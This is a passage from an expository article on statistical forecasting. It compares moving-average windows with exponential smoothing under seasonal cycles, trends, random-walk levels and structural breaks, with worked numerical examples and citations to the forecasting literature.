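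A tapered window makes the jump smaller. Nau suggests giving the newest and oldest observations half the weight of the others, so that an outlier enters the average in two smaller steps and leaves it in two. In a nine-term window, the end weights become 1/16 and the other seven become 1/8. The average age is still 4, but the effective sample size falls from 9 to 8.5.

### A seasonal cycle

Suppose monthly sales follow a smooth annual wave, 10 units above the level at the peak and 10 below it at the trough. A twelve-month moving average always contains one complete cycle, so the highs and lows cancel and the average shows only the level. Any pattern that repeats exactly every twelve months cancels in the same way, smooth or not, because each window contains every calendar month once. If the seasonal swings grow with the level of sales, the cancellation is only approximate.

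Exponential smoothing never gives all twelve months equal weight, so part of the cycle remains. The frequency response shows how much. A weighted average with fixed weights turns a regular wave into another wave with the same period, usually smaller and later. For each period, the frequency response gives the change in size, called the gain, and the delay.

Picture the seasonal wave as the height of the tip of an arrow of length 1 that turns at a steady rate. An annual cycle takes twelve months, so the arrow turns 30° a month. The smoothed wave is a second arrow, which turns at the same rate but has an unknown length g, the gain. The smoothing recursion says that

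new output = α × input + λ × previous output.

The previous output is the output arrow turned back by 30°. Rearranging, α times the input arrow equals the output arrow minus λ times the same arrow turned back by 30°. The two arrows on the right have lengths g and λg and an angle of 30° between them, so the law of cosines gives the length of their difference. On the left we have an arrow of length α. Therefore

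α = g√(1 + λ² − 2λ cos 30°), or g = α/√(1 + λ² − 2λ cos 30°).

Exponential smoothing matches a twelve-month window when α is 2/13, or about 0.154. With monthly data, this setting leaves 31% of the amplitude of a yearly seasonal cycle, so a swing of ±10 units becomes about ±3. Reducing the seasonal amplitude to 10% of its original size requires an α of about 0.05, which matches a window of more than three years.

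For a cycle of P periods, we replace 30° with 360°/P. If the window covers exactly one cycle, the matched smoothing forecast retains about the same share of the seasonal swing whatever the cycle's length. That share is 34% for quarterly data with an annual cycle, 32% for daily data with a weekly cycle, and close to 30% for long cycles.

The same arrows explain the moving average. Twelve arrows 30° apart point to the twelve hours on a clock face and cancel exactly. At other periods they may not, as the gains of the two level estimates show:

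| Length of cycle | Window, N = 12 | Smoothing, α = 2/13 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 94% | 85% |
| 24 months | 64% | 54% |
| 12 months | 0% | 31% |
| 8 months | 22% | 21% |
| 6 months | 0% | 16% |
| 2 months | 0% | 8% |

The window removes annual and half-yearly cycles completely but lets through 22% of an eight-month cycle. This unevenness is one reason DSP Guide's *Moving Average Filters*, part of a signal-processing textbook, calls the moving average an "exceptionally bad low-pass filter", meaning it is poor at keeping slow movements while blocking fast ones. The same text also calls it exceptionally good at smoothing. Exponential smoothing lets through steadily less of a cycle as cycles get shorter, but never removes one completely.

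A twelve-month window removes the seasonal cycle from the level, so the whole seasonal swing reappears in the forecast errors. Exponential smoothing leaves 31% of the swing in the level, but that remainder reaches the forecast almost three months late, a quarter of a cycle, which makes the seasonal part of the errors 3% larger than the swing itself. A forecaster who needs next month's sales has to estimate a separate effect for each calendar month and add it to the level. Holt and Winters did this with exponential smoothing, but *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* questioned that choice because the seasonal estimates tend to store random noise for long periods. Each calendar month's estimate gets only one new observation a year.

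### Series on which a matched pair behaves differently

Exponential smoothing works better when the level jumps now and then and large errors matter disproportionately more. Both methods have the same total bias after a step, but the window responds more slowly at first, and its larger early errors count for more when squared. The squared biases over the whole adjustment total 2.8 times the squared step for smoothing and 3.5 times for the window. With longer memories, smoothing's total approaches three-quarters of the window's. A user who needs the forecast to be within 10% of the step from its new level may still prefer the window, which takes nine observations to get there, compared with eleven for smoothing.

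Smoothing also forecasts slow waves better than the window does, because the window's longer delay matters more than its better preservation of their amplitude. With the twelve-month pair, the amplitude of the one-month-ahead errors on a five-year cycle is 65% of the cycle's amplitude for the window and 58% for smoothing. On a two-year cycle, the figures are 125% and 92%, so the window does worse than a constant forecast at the cycle's mean. This may help explain why smoothing did better on Nau's wavy series.

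If a series has a strong, stable seasonal pattern, a moving window tracks its level better than exponential smoothing does, provided the window covers a whole number of seasonal cycles. A nine-month window leaves 30% of an annual cycle's amplitude in the estimate, only somewhat less than the 40% left by exponential smoothing with the matching α of 0.2.

The choice is less clear for rare outliers. Nau thinks the window's late jump is probably worse than smoothing's stronger first reaction. The two are equal by squared error, since the squared displacements add up to one-ninth of the squared outlier for both forecasts. The window is safer if one very wrong forecast would be costly, as when the shop orders perishable stock. Smoothing is easier to work with if someone has to explain every change in the forecast, because the forecast changes only in response to a new error.

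## Balancing bias against variance when the level drifts

The best setting minimizes the total that noise and lag add to the mean squared error, and it depends on how the level moves. We measure all variances in multiples of σ², the variance of the noise, so an error variance of 0.2 means 0.2σ².

### A constant level

If the level never moves, the estimate's only error comes from noise. The estimate's variance, as found earlier, is α/(2 − α) for exponential smoothing and 1/N for the moving average, so a longer memory is always better. The gains soon become small, though, because the next observation's own noise adds 1 to the forecast's error variance whatever the setting. With α = 0.2 or N = 9, the total is 1.11.

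The formula α/(2 − α) assumes that the starting value has faded. Matsubara, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Smoothing for Time Series of Random Objects*, give the full expression for a forecaster who starts from the first observation and then updates T times:

λ²ᵀ + (1 − λ²ᵀ) × α/(2 − α).

For the shop's ten weeks, T is 9, and the variance is 0.127 with α = 0.2 and 0.413 with α = 0.05. A smaller α can make the forecast noisier on a short record because it leaves more weight on the first observation. Here, α = 0.05 leaves 63% of the weight on the first week's sales. A plain average of the ten weeks would have a variance of 0.1. Matsubara and colleagues extend smoothing to series of covariance matrices, probability distributions and curves, and prove that the same expression is an upper limit on the error for these series.

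### A steady trend

Now let the level rise by b every period, with b measured in standard deviations of the noise. The lag bias is then b/α for smoothing and b(N + 1)/2 for the window. Adding its square to the variance gives the mean squared error in forecasting the next level:

smoothing: α/(2 − α) + b²/α²

window: 1/N + b²(N + 1)²/4.

Substituting α = 2/(N + 1) turns each term of the first line into the corresponding term of the second. A matched pair therefore has exactly the same mean squared error on a steady trend, whatever the slope. The table below compares three matched pairs for b = 0.05. Its last column includes the noise in the next observation.

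| α | N | Noise | Squared lag bias | One-step error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.053 | 0.250 | 1.303 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 1.174 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 1.266 |

The middle pair is nearly optimal. Setting the derivatives to zero gives α³ = b²(2 − α)² and N²(N + 1) = 2/b², so for b = 0.05 the best values are α = 0.201 and N = 8.96. When α is small, the first equation simplifies to α ≈ (2b)^(2/3), so if the trend is eight times as steep, the best α is about four times as large.

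The best α also depends on the horizon. For a forecast twelve periods ahead, the lag is b(11 + 1/α), and the best α rises from 0.20 to 0.32.

A steady trend is also a worst case. Bernardi, Lanconelli and Lauria (2024), in *A Novel Theoretical Framework for Exponential Smoothing*, consider any level that moves by at most K per period, in either direction and in any pattern. With independent noise, they prove that the long-run mean squared error in estimating the current level is at most

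α/(2 − α) + K²(1 − α)²/α².

Their second term has (1 − α)/α where ours has 1/α because they compare the estimate with the current level, while we compare it with the next one. A level that rises by K every period reaches this limit.

Bernardi and colleagues' theorem also includes a term for noise that is correlated from period to period. In one pair of their simulations, the level rises by 0.1 per period, α is 0.1 and the noise has variance 1. They observe that the estimate stays closer to the level when neighbouring noise values are negatively correlated than when they are positively correlated. By their formula, however, lag contributes 0.81 to the mean squared error in both cases, and switching from positive to negative correlation lowers the total only from 0.90 to 0.83. In a second pair, the level follows a wave so slow that lag adds very little error, and the same switch lowers the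 total from 0.09 to 0.02.

### A level that wanders

A forecaster who expected a steady trend would include it in the forecast. Smoothing without a trend term makes more sense when the level is as likely to fall as to rise. The local-level model describes such a series:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, and μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ.

Here μₜ is the level and εₜ is the noise. The level's change, ηₜ, has mean zero and is independent of the noise and of all earlier changes, so the level follows a random walk. The drift-to-noise ratio, q, is the variance of ηₜ divided by the variance of εₜ. Suppose the shop's weekly noise has a standard deviation of 4 units and q is 0.05. The level then typically changes by about 0.9 units in a week, which is too little to notice, but by about 6.4 units in a year.

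For smoothing, the error in the estimated level follows a recursion of its own. Subtracting the smoothing equation from μₜ gives

μₜ − Lₜ = (1 − α)(μₜ₋₁ − Lₜ₋₁ + ηₜ) − αεₜ.

The three random quantities on the right are independent, so their variances add. If V is the long-run variance of the error, then V = (1 − α)²(V + q) + α², and solving for V gives

V = α/(2 − α) + q(1 − α)²/(1 − (1 − α)²).

The first term comes from noise and the second from drift. Averaged over many histories, the forecast is neither too high nor too low, because the level moves up as often as down. The drift term is the average of the squared lag bias across those histories.

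For the window, each change in the level is a small step. The average still lacks (N − 1)/N of the latest change, (N − 2)/N of the one before, and so on down to 1/N. Squaring these shares, adding them up and including the noise gives

V = 1/N + q(N − 1)(2N − 1)/(6N).

In both cases, the one-step forecast error is the sum of the error in the estimated level, the next change in the level and the noise in the new observation, so its variance is V + q + 1.

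Minimising V gives the best settings:

q = α²/(1 − α), or α = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

N² = 3/q + 1/2.

With q = 0.05, the square root in the first line is 0.45 and α is exactly 0.2. The noise and drift terms are 0.111 and 0.089, so V is 0.2 and the one-step error variance is 1.25. The second line gives N = 7.8, which rounds to 8. The window's terms are then 0.125 and 0.109, and its one-step error variance is 1.284, or 2.75% more. In the shop's units, the typical error is 4.47 for exponential smoothing, 4.53 for the window, and 5.73 for a forecast that repeats last week's sales.

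### Why smoothing is the best forecast here

In 1960 Muth proved that, for a long series from the local-level model, exponential smoothing with the right α has the smallest mean squared error of any weighted sum of past observations. Muth also showed that the best forecast for the next period is the best forecast for every later period. Future changes in the level are unpredictable, so each further period adds q to the error variance, whatever the value of α. The best α for this model is therefore the same at every horizon.

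Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, restates Muth's formula for the forgetting factor, which in our notation is

λ = 1 + q/2 − √(q + q²/4).

For q = 0.05 this gives 1.025 − 0.225 = 0.8. Lang also showed that the result was a special case of work in Herman Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis. Wold wrote more than two decades before Muth, but never stated the result as a single theorem.

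The Kalman filter makes the result easier to understand. Suppose the current estimate of the level has error variance V. By the next period the level has moved, so the variance has grown to V + q. The new observation is a second, independent estimate of the level, with error variance 1. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives the new observation a weight of

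(V + q)/(V + q + 1).

The variance of the combined estimate also equals this number. After enough observations the variance stops changing, so V equals the weight, α. Substituting α for V gives q = α²/(1 − α) again. The one-step error variance is then 1/(1 − α), and a fraction α of it comes from not knowing the level. This agrees with Nau's reading of α as the share of a forecast error that reflects a lasting change.

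With no prior knowledge of the level, the filter gives the first observation a weight of 1 when it arrives. With q = 0.05, the next four get 0.51, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, and the tenth gets 0.205. On the shop's ten weeks of sales, the forecast is 54.94, compared with 54.91 for a constant α of 0.2 started at the first observation. If q were zero, the weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the filter would compute the plain average.

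Smoothing can also be read as an optimisation method that takes a step toward each new observation. *Gradient-based filtering under misspecification* (2025) derives the step size that minimises an upper bound on the mean squared error of such methods. For the local-level model, this step size is the filter's long-run variance just before each observation, V + q. In our example it is 0.25, which again gives a smoothing weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

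### The same model as ARIMA(0,1,1)

Many textbooks and programs describe the series for which exponential smoothing is optimal as ARIMA(0,1,1). The numbers mean that the model uses no past values directly, takes the difference between successive observations once, and includes one past error. Statisticians call the past error a moving-average term, but it is unrelated to a moving window.

In *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, Pollock gives a short proof that the two models agree. In our notation, the change from one observation to the next is ηₜ + εₜ − εₜ₋₁, which has variance 2 + q. Neighbouring changes share one noise value with opposite signs, so their covariance is −1. Changes further apart are uncorrelated. The correlation between neighbouring changes is therefore −1/(2 + q), or −0.488 for q = 0.05.

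The series eₜ − θeₜ₋₁, where the errors e are independent, has the same pattern, with a correlation of −θ/(1 + θ²). Equating the two correlations gives θ = 0.8 or θ = 1.25. Only a value below 1 lets the forecaster recover the errors from past data, so θ is 0.8, which equals λ. The forecast for the next period is yₜ − λeₜ. Since yₜ is the old forecast plus eₜ, the new forecast is the old forecast plus αeₜ, which is the error-correction form of smoothing.

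Snyder (1988), in *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing*, points out that the Kalman filter for the local-level model always gives an α between 0 and 1, while ARIMA(0,1,1) allows values up to 2. When α is above 1, the forecast moves past the latest observation. This is best when a rise tends to follow a rise, which never happens in the local-level model because its successive changes are always negatively correlated.

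When a price follows a pure random walk, for example, successive changes in its annual averages have a correlation of about 0.25, and the best α is about 1.27. Some researchers rejected values of α above 1 because they amplify noise. Snyder answered that economic series with a strong business cycle can need them to keep the forecast from lagging.

Snyder built the smoothing recursion into the model. Each observation is the previous level plus an error, and the level then moves by α times that error. The series has only one source of randomness, and α becomes a property of the series instead of a choice by the forecaster. Gardner reports that F. R. Johnston objected that this was an estimation procedure and not really a model. Snyder and colleagues replied that both versions are special cases of a more general one. For a given α between 0 and 1, the two versions lead to the same forecasts,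 so a forecaster who only wants next week's number can use either.

A good fit to ARIMA(0,1,1) is also only weak evidence that the level follows a random walk. Gardner discusses a study of economic series that agencies had summed or averaged over time before publishing. This aggregation destroyed information about how the original series moved and made the published figures resemble ARIMA(0,1,1).

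Muth's result applies only to weighted sums. If the noise and the level changes are normally distributed, no other forecast of any kind does better than smoothing on average. But a level that stays constant for months and then jumps can have the same q as one that changes slightly every week. Smoothing is still the best weighted sum for the level that jumps, although a forecaster who recognises the jump can do better by changing the weights.

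### The best window is shorter than the matched one

Under the conversion rule, α = 0.2 corresponds to nine observations, yet the best window for the same series has eight. Eliminating q from the two formulas for the best settings gives the exact relation:

N² = 3(1 − α)/α² + 1/2.

The best window length, N, is very nearly √3 × (1/α − 1/2). The matched window's length is 2 × (1/α − 1/2), so the best window is about 87% (√3/2) as long. When α is small, the best window is close to √3/α and the matched window is close to 2/α.

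This is because random changes in the level add up differently from a steady trend. On a trend, every change has the same sign, and a matched pair lags equally. In a random walk, the changes partly cancel, and the squares of the missing shares add up instead. For a matched pair with a long memory, the window's total is about a third higher than smoothing's, as it is after a single step. Shortening the window reduces this excess but adds some noise.

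The best settings and their one-step error variances for a range of drift-to-noise ratios are:

| q | Best α | Best N | Smoothing | Window | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 55 | 1.032 | 1.037 | 0.47% |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 17 | 1.105 | 1.121 | 1.40% |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 8 | 1.250 | 1.284 | 2.75% |
| 0.2 | 0.358 | 4 | 1.558 | 1.625 | 4.28% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 3 | 2.000 | 2.111 | 5.56% |
| 2 | 0.732 | 1 or 2 | 3.732 | 4.000 | 7.18% |

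Johnston and colleagues (1999), in *Some properties of a simple moving average when applied to forecasting*, worked out the best window length for this model and found that the window's forecast error variance is typically less than 3% above that of smoothing. In the table, the gap stays below 3% when the level moves slowly enough that the best α is below about 0.22. Such values are common in stock control, but the gap exceeds 3% for faster-moving levels. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the small gap may explain why comparisons on real data had not produced a clear winner.

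The gap looks small partly because both forecasts' errors include the noise in the next observation. At q = 0.05, the window's error variance for the level itself is 17% higher than smoothing's (0.234 compared with 0.2). This difference matters more when the shop forecasts a total. If it orders four weeks of stock at a time, the weekly noise partly cancels, but an error in the level affects all four weeks in the same direction. The error variance of the four-week total is 8.70 for smoothing and 9.25 for the window, a gap of 6.3%.

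*Old dog, new tricks* (Svetunkov and Petropoulos, 2017) contains a misprint in the relation between the best α and the best window length, which it quotes from Johnston and colleagues. Equation (1) has 2(1 − α)/α² under the square root where the derivation requires 3(1 − α)/α². With the 2, the best window for α = 0.2 would be 6.4 observations instead of 7.8. Equation (2), which gives α for a known window length, is correct.

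The formula pairs the window length and α that suit the same series, and these settings need not produce the same forecast. A window of one observation corresponds to α = 0.87, although smoothing repeats the last value, as that window does, only when α is 1. Svetunkov and Petropoulos misunderstand the formula when they call it approximate for this reason. When q = 6, the best window length is exactly 1, but smoothing does slightly better by keeping 13% of its weight on earlier observations.

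A stronger point in the window's favour is that the moving average is also the best forecast for a certain series, in which each new value is the average of the previous N values plus an independent error. After a surprise of 10 units with N = 9, this series eventually settles 2 units higher, just as a series suited to α = 0.2 does, but the surprise affects the later values unevenly, with a drop when it leaves the window. It is harder to see why customers would behave this way than why a level would wander, but a company that sets each month's orders from a moving average of past orders could produce a similar series.

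Averaging a short and a long window comes closer to the accuracy of exponential smoothing. Boylan and Johnston (2003), in *Optimality and robustness of combinations of moving averages*, found that the best combination is only slightly less accurate than smoothing, and that weighting both windows equally is almost as accurate as the best combination. At q = 0.05, for example, the average of a 4-week and a 13-week window has a one-step error variance of 1.262, less than 1% above that of smoothing.

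### What a wrong setting costs

A forecaster rarely knows q, so it helps that the error changes little near the best setting. These are the results for smoothing when q = 0.05:

| α | Noise | Drift | One-step error variance | Above the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.463 | 1.538 | 23.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.213 | 1.316 | 5.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.261 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 1.250 | 0% |
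| 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.048 | 1.275 | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 1.328 | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 1.719 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.050 | 64.0% |

Halving α from its best value raises the error variance by 5.3%, and doubling α raises it by 6.3%, so the typical error rises by only about 3% in both cases. An α of 0.1 would be right for a drift-to-noise ratio of q = 0.011 and an α of 0.4 for q = 0.267, so the forecaster has to misjudge q by a factor of about five to lose this much accuracy. Similarly, any window length from 5 to 12 keeps the error variance within 2% of that of the best window.

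Setting α far too low is riskier than setting it far too high. Raising α can never do worse than repeating the last value, which here gives an error variance 64% above the minimum. Lowering it has no such limit, because the drift term grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. At α = 0.02 the error variance is already 2.27. If the level might be moving much faster than it seems, a somewhat larger α is safer.

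Boylan and Johnston compared how smoothing and their combined windows perform when the forecaster has misjudged q. The combination was more robust when the series had less noise relative to drift than expected, and smoothing was more robust when it had more, but the differences are small. With the 4-week and 13-week windows and α = 0.2, the combination's error variance for the level is 6% above smoothing's at q = 0.05. The gap narrows to 4% if q is really four times as large and widens to 7% if it is a quarter as large.

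Methods with a trend term also seem to lose little accuracy when their smoothing parameters are not ideal. Harrison (1967), in *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting*, compared Brown's one-parameter method with Holt's two-parameter method on a model of a drifting trend. Within the usual range of settings, using one parameter instead of two raised the standard error of the one-step forecast by at most 1.6%.

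All these percentages assume that the local-level model is right. Gardner's review covers several studies in which it was wrong, including some of series that tend to return to a fixed mean, and concludes that simple smoothing is the most robust forecasting method. It also describes a simulation by Rob Hyndman in which the data did come from an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. Even then, choosing automatically among three types of ARIMA model gave significantly larger errors than always using simple smoothing, because the procedure often picked the wrong model.

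### The level as a smooth curve

Gijbels, Pope and Wand (1999), in *Understanding exponential smoothing via kernel regression*, treated the moving level as a fixed but unknown curve rather than a random walk. Kernel regression estimates such a curve at any point by taking a weighted average of nearby observations. A function called the kernel sets the weights, and the bandwidth determines how quickly they fall with distance.

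*Exponential Smoothing of Time Series and Kernel Regression* (Richardson, 2003) explains that exponential smoothing, with its weights rescaled to add up to 1, is a kernel estimate at the next point in time. The kernel is exponential and one-sided, since there are no observations from the future. Its bandwidth is the time constant from the conversion table, −1/ln λ periods, which is 4.5 periods for α = 0.2. A moving window is the same kind of estimate with a flat kernel.

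When the noise is independent, the same bandwidth is best for predicting the next observation and for estimating the level. If the noise is positively correlated, the best bandwidth for prediction is shorter. Part of this week's noise will still be present next week, so following it improves a sales forecast but not an estimate of the level.

The best window length depends on how the level is assumed to move. Suppose we collect a hundred times as many observations over the same period, each as noisy as before. If the level follows a smooth curve, each step is a hundred times smaller, and by the steady-trend formula the best window contains about 22 times as many observations. If the level is a random walk, the variance of each step is a hundred times smaller, and the best window contains only 10 times as many. In calendar time, the window shrinks to about a fifth of its former length for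 the smooth curve and to a tenth for the random walk.

Nishi (2024), in *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression*, found the same dependence for regression coefficients that change over time. Researchers who estimate these coefficients with a two-sided kernel commonly shrink the bandwidth, as a share of the record, in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of observations. Nishi proved that this rule is valid only for sufficiently smooth changes, and that for a random walk the bandwidth should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root. If a bandwidth suited a random walk before the hundredfold increase in observations, the usual rule would make it about four times too long afterward.

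These rates apply when more observations come from the same stretch of time. If q stays the same, a shop that keeps recording weekly sales has no reason to lengthen its window as the record grows.

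## After a sudden change: cut old data off or fade it out

Data go out of date gradually when a level wanders, but the level can also move overnight, for example when a competitor closes or a shop changes how it counts sales. All earlier data are then off by the same amount. Economists call such a change a structural break, and the period between two breaks a regime. A forecaster can cut off the old regime with a window or fade it out with exponential smoothing. Cutting works better after a large break with a known date, and fading works better after a small or doubtful one. If the forecaster knows both the date and the size of the break, the best approach is to keep all the old data and give them the same low weight.

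### A jump with a known date

Suppose the level was constant for a long time, then jumped by Δ and has stayed at its new value for d observations. The noise has variance σ². As before, we measure the mean squared error in forecasting the next level, leaving out the next observation's own noise.

A window of d observations or fewer contains only new data, so its error is σ² divided by its length. If the length s is greater than d, a share 1 − d/s of the window comes from the old regime and is off by Δ. The error is then

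σ²/s + Δ²(1 − d/s)².

At s = d the second term is zero, and because it is a square, it grows very slowly at first. The first term falls as soon as the window gets longer. A window that reaches slightly past the break therefore has a smaller error than one that stops there. Setting the derivative with respect to 1/s to zero gives the best share of old data:

1 − d/s = σ²/(2dΔ²), or s = d/(1 − σ²/(2dΔ²)).

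The error at this length is σ²/d − σ⁴/(4d²Δ²). If 2dΔ² is less than σ², the error keeps falling as the window grows, so the best window is the whole record.

With σ = 1, d = 10 and Δ = 0.5, the ten new observations alone give an error of 0.100. The best share of old data is 20%, which means a window of 12.5 observations and an error of 0.090. A real window must hold a whole number of observations, but 12 and 13 both give 0.090 too. With Δ = 2, the best share is only 1.25%, which means a window of 10.13 observations and an error of 0.099. No real window achieves this, because including even one old observation raises the error to 0.124, so after a jump this large the window should stop at the break.

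Exponential smoothing still lacks (1 − α)ᵈ of a step after d observations, so its error is

σ²α/(2 − α) + Δ²(1 − α)²ᵈ.

For Δ = 0.5, the best α is about 0.11 and gives 0.083, better than any window. For Δ = 2, the best α is about 0.225 and gives 0.151, about 1.5 times the value from using the new data alone.

A third option is to average each regime separately and combine the two averages. The old average has almost no noise because its history is long, but it is off by Δ. The new average has variance σ²/d and no bias. If the old average gets weight p, the error is (1 − p)²σ²/d + p²Δ², which is smallest when

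p = 1/(1 + dΔ²/σ²).

Every old observation then gets the same low weight, and every new one gets the same high weight. For Δ = 0.5, the old regime gets 29% of the total weight and the error is 0.071. For Δ = 2, it gets 2.4% and the error is 0.098.

| Jump Δ | New data only | Best window | Best smoothing (α) | Two-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.048 (0.045) | 0.038 |
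| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.083 (0.11) | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.117 (0.17) | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.151 (0.225) | 0.098 |

Smoothing beats the best window after small jumps because it spreads the weight it gives to old data over many observations. With α = 0.11, about 31% of the weight is on old data, close to the ideal 29%. The best window puts 20% of its weight on two or three old observations, which do little to reduce the noise. Smoothing loses this advantage when the jump exceeds about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise. A large α is then needed to remove the old level, but it also puts too little weight on the earlier observations of the new regime.

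This second problem grows as the new regime gets older. After a jump of 2, even a smoothing forecast with the ideal α for each case has an error 18% higher than that of a forecast using only the new data when there are three new observations, 51% higher when there are ten, and 86% higher when there are forty.

### Why the best weights are flat within a regime

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the best weights for both kinds of change. After a single break, all observations from one regime have the same bias, so the forecast's bias depends only on that regime's total weight. Equal weights within a regime minimize the noise for any given total, so the best weights change only at the break.

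With n old observations, d new ones and σ = 1, each old observation gets weight 1/(n + d + ndΔ²) and each new one gets 1 + nΔ² times as much. The mean squared error of the forecast level equals the weight on each new observation. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already proposed weights that vary between regimes, and found in simulations that these weights reduced the forecast error.

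If the level changes a little every period, each observation has a different bias. Each step back in time adds another change between the observation and the present, so the best weights fall at every step. Pesaran and colleagues show that for a random walk these weights are nearly exponential when the record is long and the forgetting factor is not too close to 1. Their result is Muth's with a correction for short records.

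When there are two breaks, the best weights can be largest on the oldest data. In one of the paper's examples, the first 30 observations come from a level 0.5 below the current one, the next 30 from a level 1.5 above it, and the last 40 from the current level. The best weights per observation are 0.0136, 0.0046 and 0.0113, respectively. Because the two earlier levels lie on opposite sides of the current one, their biases almost cancel with these weights. The error is 0.011, less than half the 0.025 from using the last 40 observations alone. But the forecaster has to know the sizes of both breaks, since a mistake about either one leaves some bias.

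### Regressions and other models

The same compromise applies when a forecaster fits a whole model to past data instead of estimating a level. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) studied regressions whose coefficients change at a break. It proved, for predictors unrelated to the regression's errors, that including data from before the break can reduce the mean squared error, although the usual advice was to use only the data after it. The best share of old data is larger when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the noise increased at the break. If the noise was much greater before the break, the old data may not be worth including.

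Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, extended the analysis to a wide range of models, including neural networks. Weighted risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest weighted average loss on past data. With squared loss and a model that predicts a single constant, the best constant is a weighted average of the observations, so the moving average and exponential smoothing are both special cases.

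Brock and Nagler split the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible model, into two terms. The learning term measures how far the fitted model is from the best model for the weighted past. It shrinks as the effective sample size grows. The drift term measures how far the best model for the weighted past is from the best model for the next observation. For a window of length s that reaches past a break, the excess error is at most a constant times

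c/sᵇ + C²Δ²(1 − d/s)².

Here Δ is the typical difference between the old and new regimes' best predictions, and C allows for a change in the predictors' distribution. The constant c grows with the complexity of the model, and b determines how fast the learning term shrinks with more data. With c = σ², b = 1 and C = 1, this is the window formula we started with. For a linear regression, c is proportional to the number of coefficients, so a regression with more coefficients can gain more from old data. For a more flexible model that fits a curve in steps, b is 2/3, and doubling the window reduces the learning term by 37% instead of 50%.

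The break result needs several assumptions:

- The loss is squared error, the outcomes are bounded and the weights are not negative.
- The predictors' distribution changes only to a limited extent, and dependence between observations fades quickly with time.
- All observations within a regime have the same distribution, and the next observation belongs to the current regime.
- The window reaches no further back than the previous regime.

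The third assumption matters most for a sales forecaster, because it rules out drift and seasonal patterns within a regime. The formula also bounds the error only up to an unstated constant. It shows how the best window changes with the break and the model, but a shop can't use it to choose between 12 weeks and 15.

In one simulation of a simple average, the level jumped by 0.1 with 256 observations still to come. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.35 and stayed the same for several observations at a time. The best window was close to the number of observations since the jump. If we adjust the window formula for the repeated noise, the best length is about 307 observations, including 51 from before the jump. With independent noise, it would be about 262.

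### When the date and size are unknown

The comparisons so far assume that the forecaster knows when the level jumped and by how much. Estimating these from the same noisy series can cost more than ignoring the break. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, measured this cost. They compared forecasts from the full sample with forecasts that use only the data after the break, and expressed the size of the break as

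ζ = Δ²/(σ²/d + σ²/n).

ζ is the squared jump divided by the variance of the difference between the two regimes' averages. With a long history it is dΔ²/σ², the quantity in the two-step weights. If the date of the break is known, cutting off the old data is better when √ζ is above 1. If the forecaster must estimate the date, √ζ has to exceed about 1.2 for a break 85% of the way through the sample and about 3 for a break 15% of the way through.

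Pesaran and colleagues ran simulations with 100 observations and a jump just before the last ten. The table shows the mean squared forecast error as a fraction of the error from a plain average of all 100. These figures include the noise in the next observation.

| Method | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step weights, date and size known | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Two-step weights, date and size estimated | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
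| New data only, date estimated | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Exponential smoothing, α estimated | 0.984 | 0.847 | 0.337 |
| Weights averaged over all break dates | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Weights averaged over dates in the last quarter | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 |

After a jump of 0.5, looking for the break made the forecasts slightly worse. After a jump of 2, the estimated date was so accurate that the forecasts were almost as good as with full knowledge of the break.

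The method in the last two rows averages the best weights over all the dates when the break might have happened, instead of estimating the break. In a long record, the size of the break hardly affects these weights, and an observation of age k gets a weight roughly proportional to ln(T/k), where T is the length of the record. With 100 observations, an observation of age 10 has half the weight of one of age 1. When the break was known to fall in roughly the last quarter of the record, averaging over only those dates cut the relative error from 0.662 to 0.316 after the largest jump.

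Pesaran and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion from simulated regressions. They found it better to estimate the break date if the break is large and to combine several windows if it is small. Their method for estimating the best window directly was usually slightly worse than using the data after the estimated break, because it also needs an estimate of the break's size. In some of their experiments with large breaks after observation 75 of 100, the estimated date was around observation 62 on average, so the windows had almost 40 observations instead of 25. Some of the success of "post-break" forecasts therefore came from accidentally including older data.

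### Averaging over windows or forgetting factors

Another way to avoid choosing a date is to make forecasts from several windows and average them. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, showed that averaging always reduces the bias from a break compared with using the longest window alone. It also lowers the mean squared error for all but the smallest breaks.

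The reduction can be modest. Suppose we have 100 observations, the last ten of them from a new level, and we average the forecasts from every window between 5 and 100 observations long. Observations from the old level still get 70% of the weight, compared with 90% in the plain average. After a jump of 0.5, the error in the level is 0.141, compared with 0.213 for the plain average and 0.100 for the new data alone. Averaging many windows is in effect the same as using one set of slowly declining weights, and in this example they decline too slowly.

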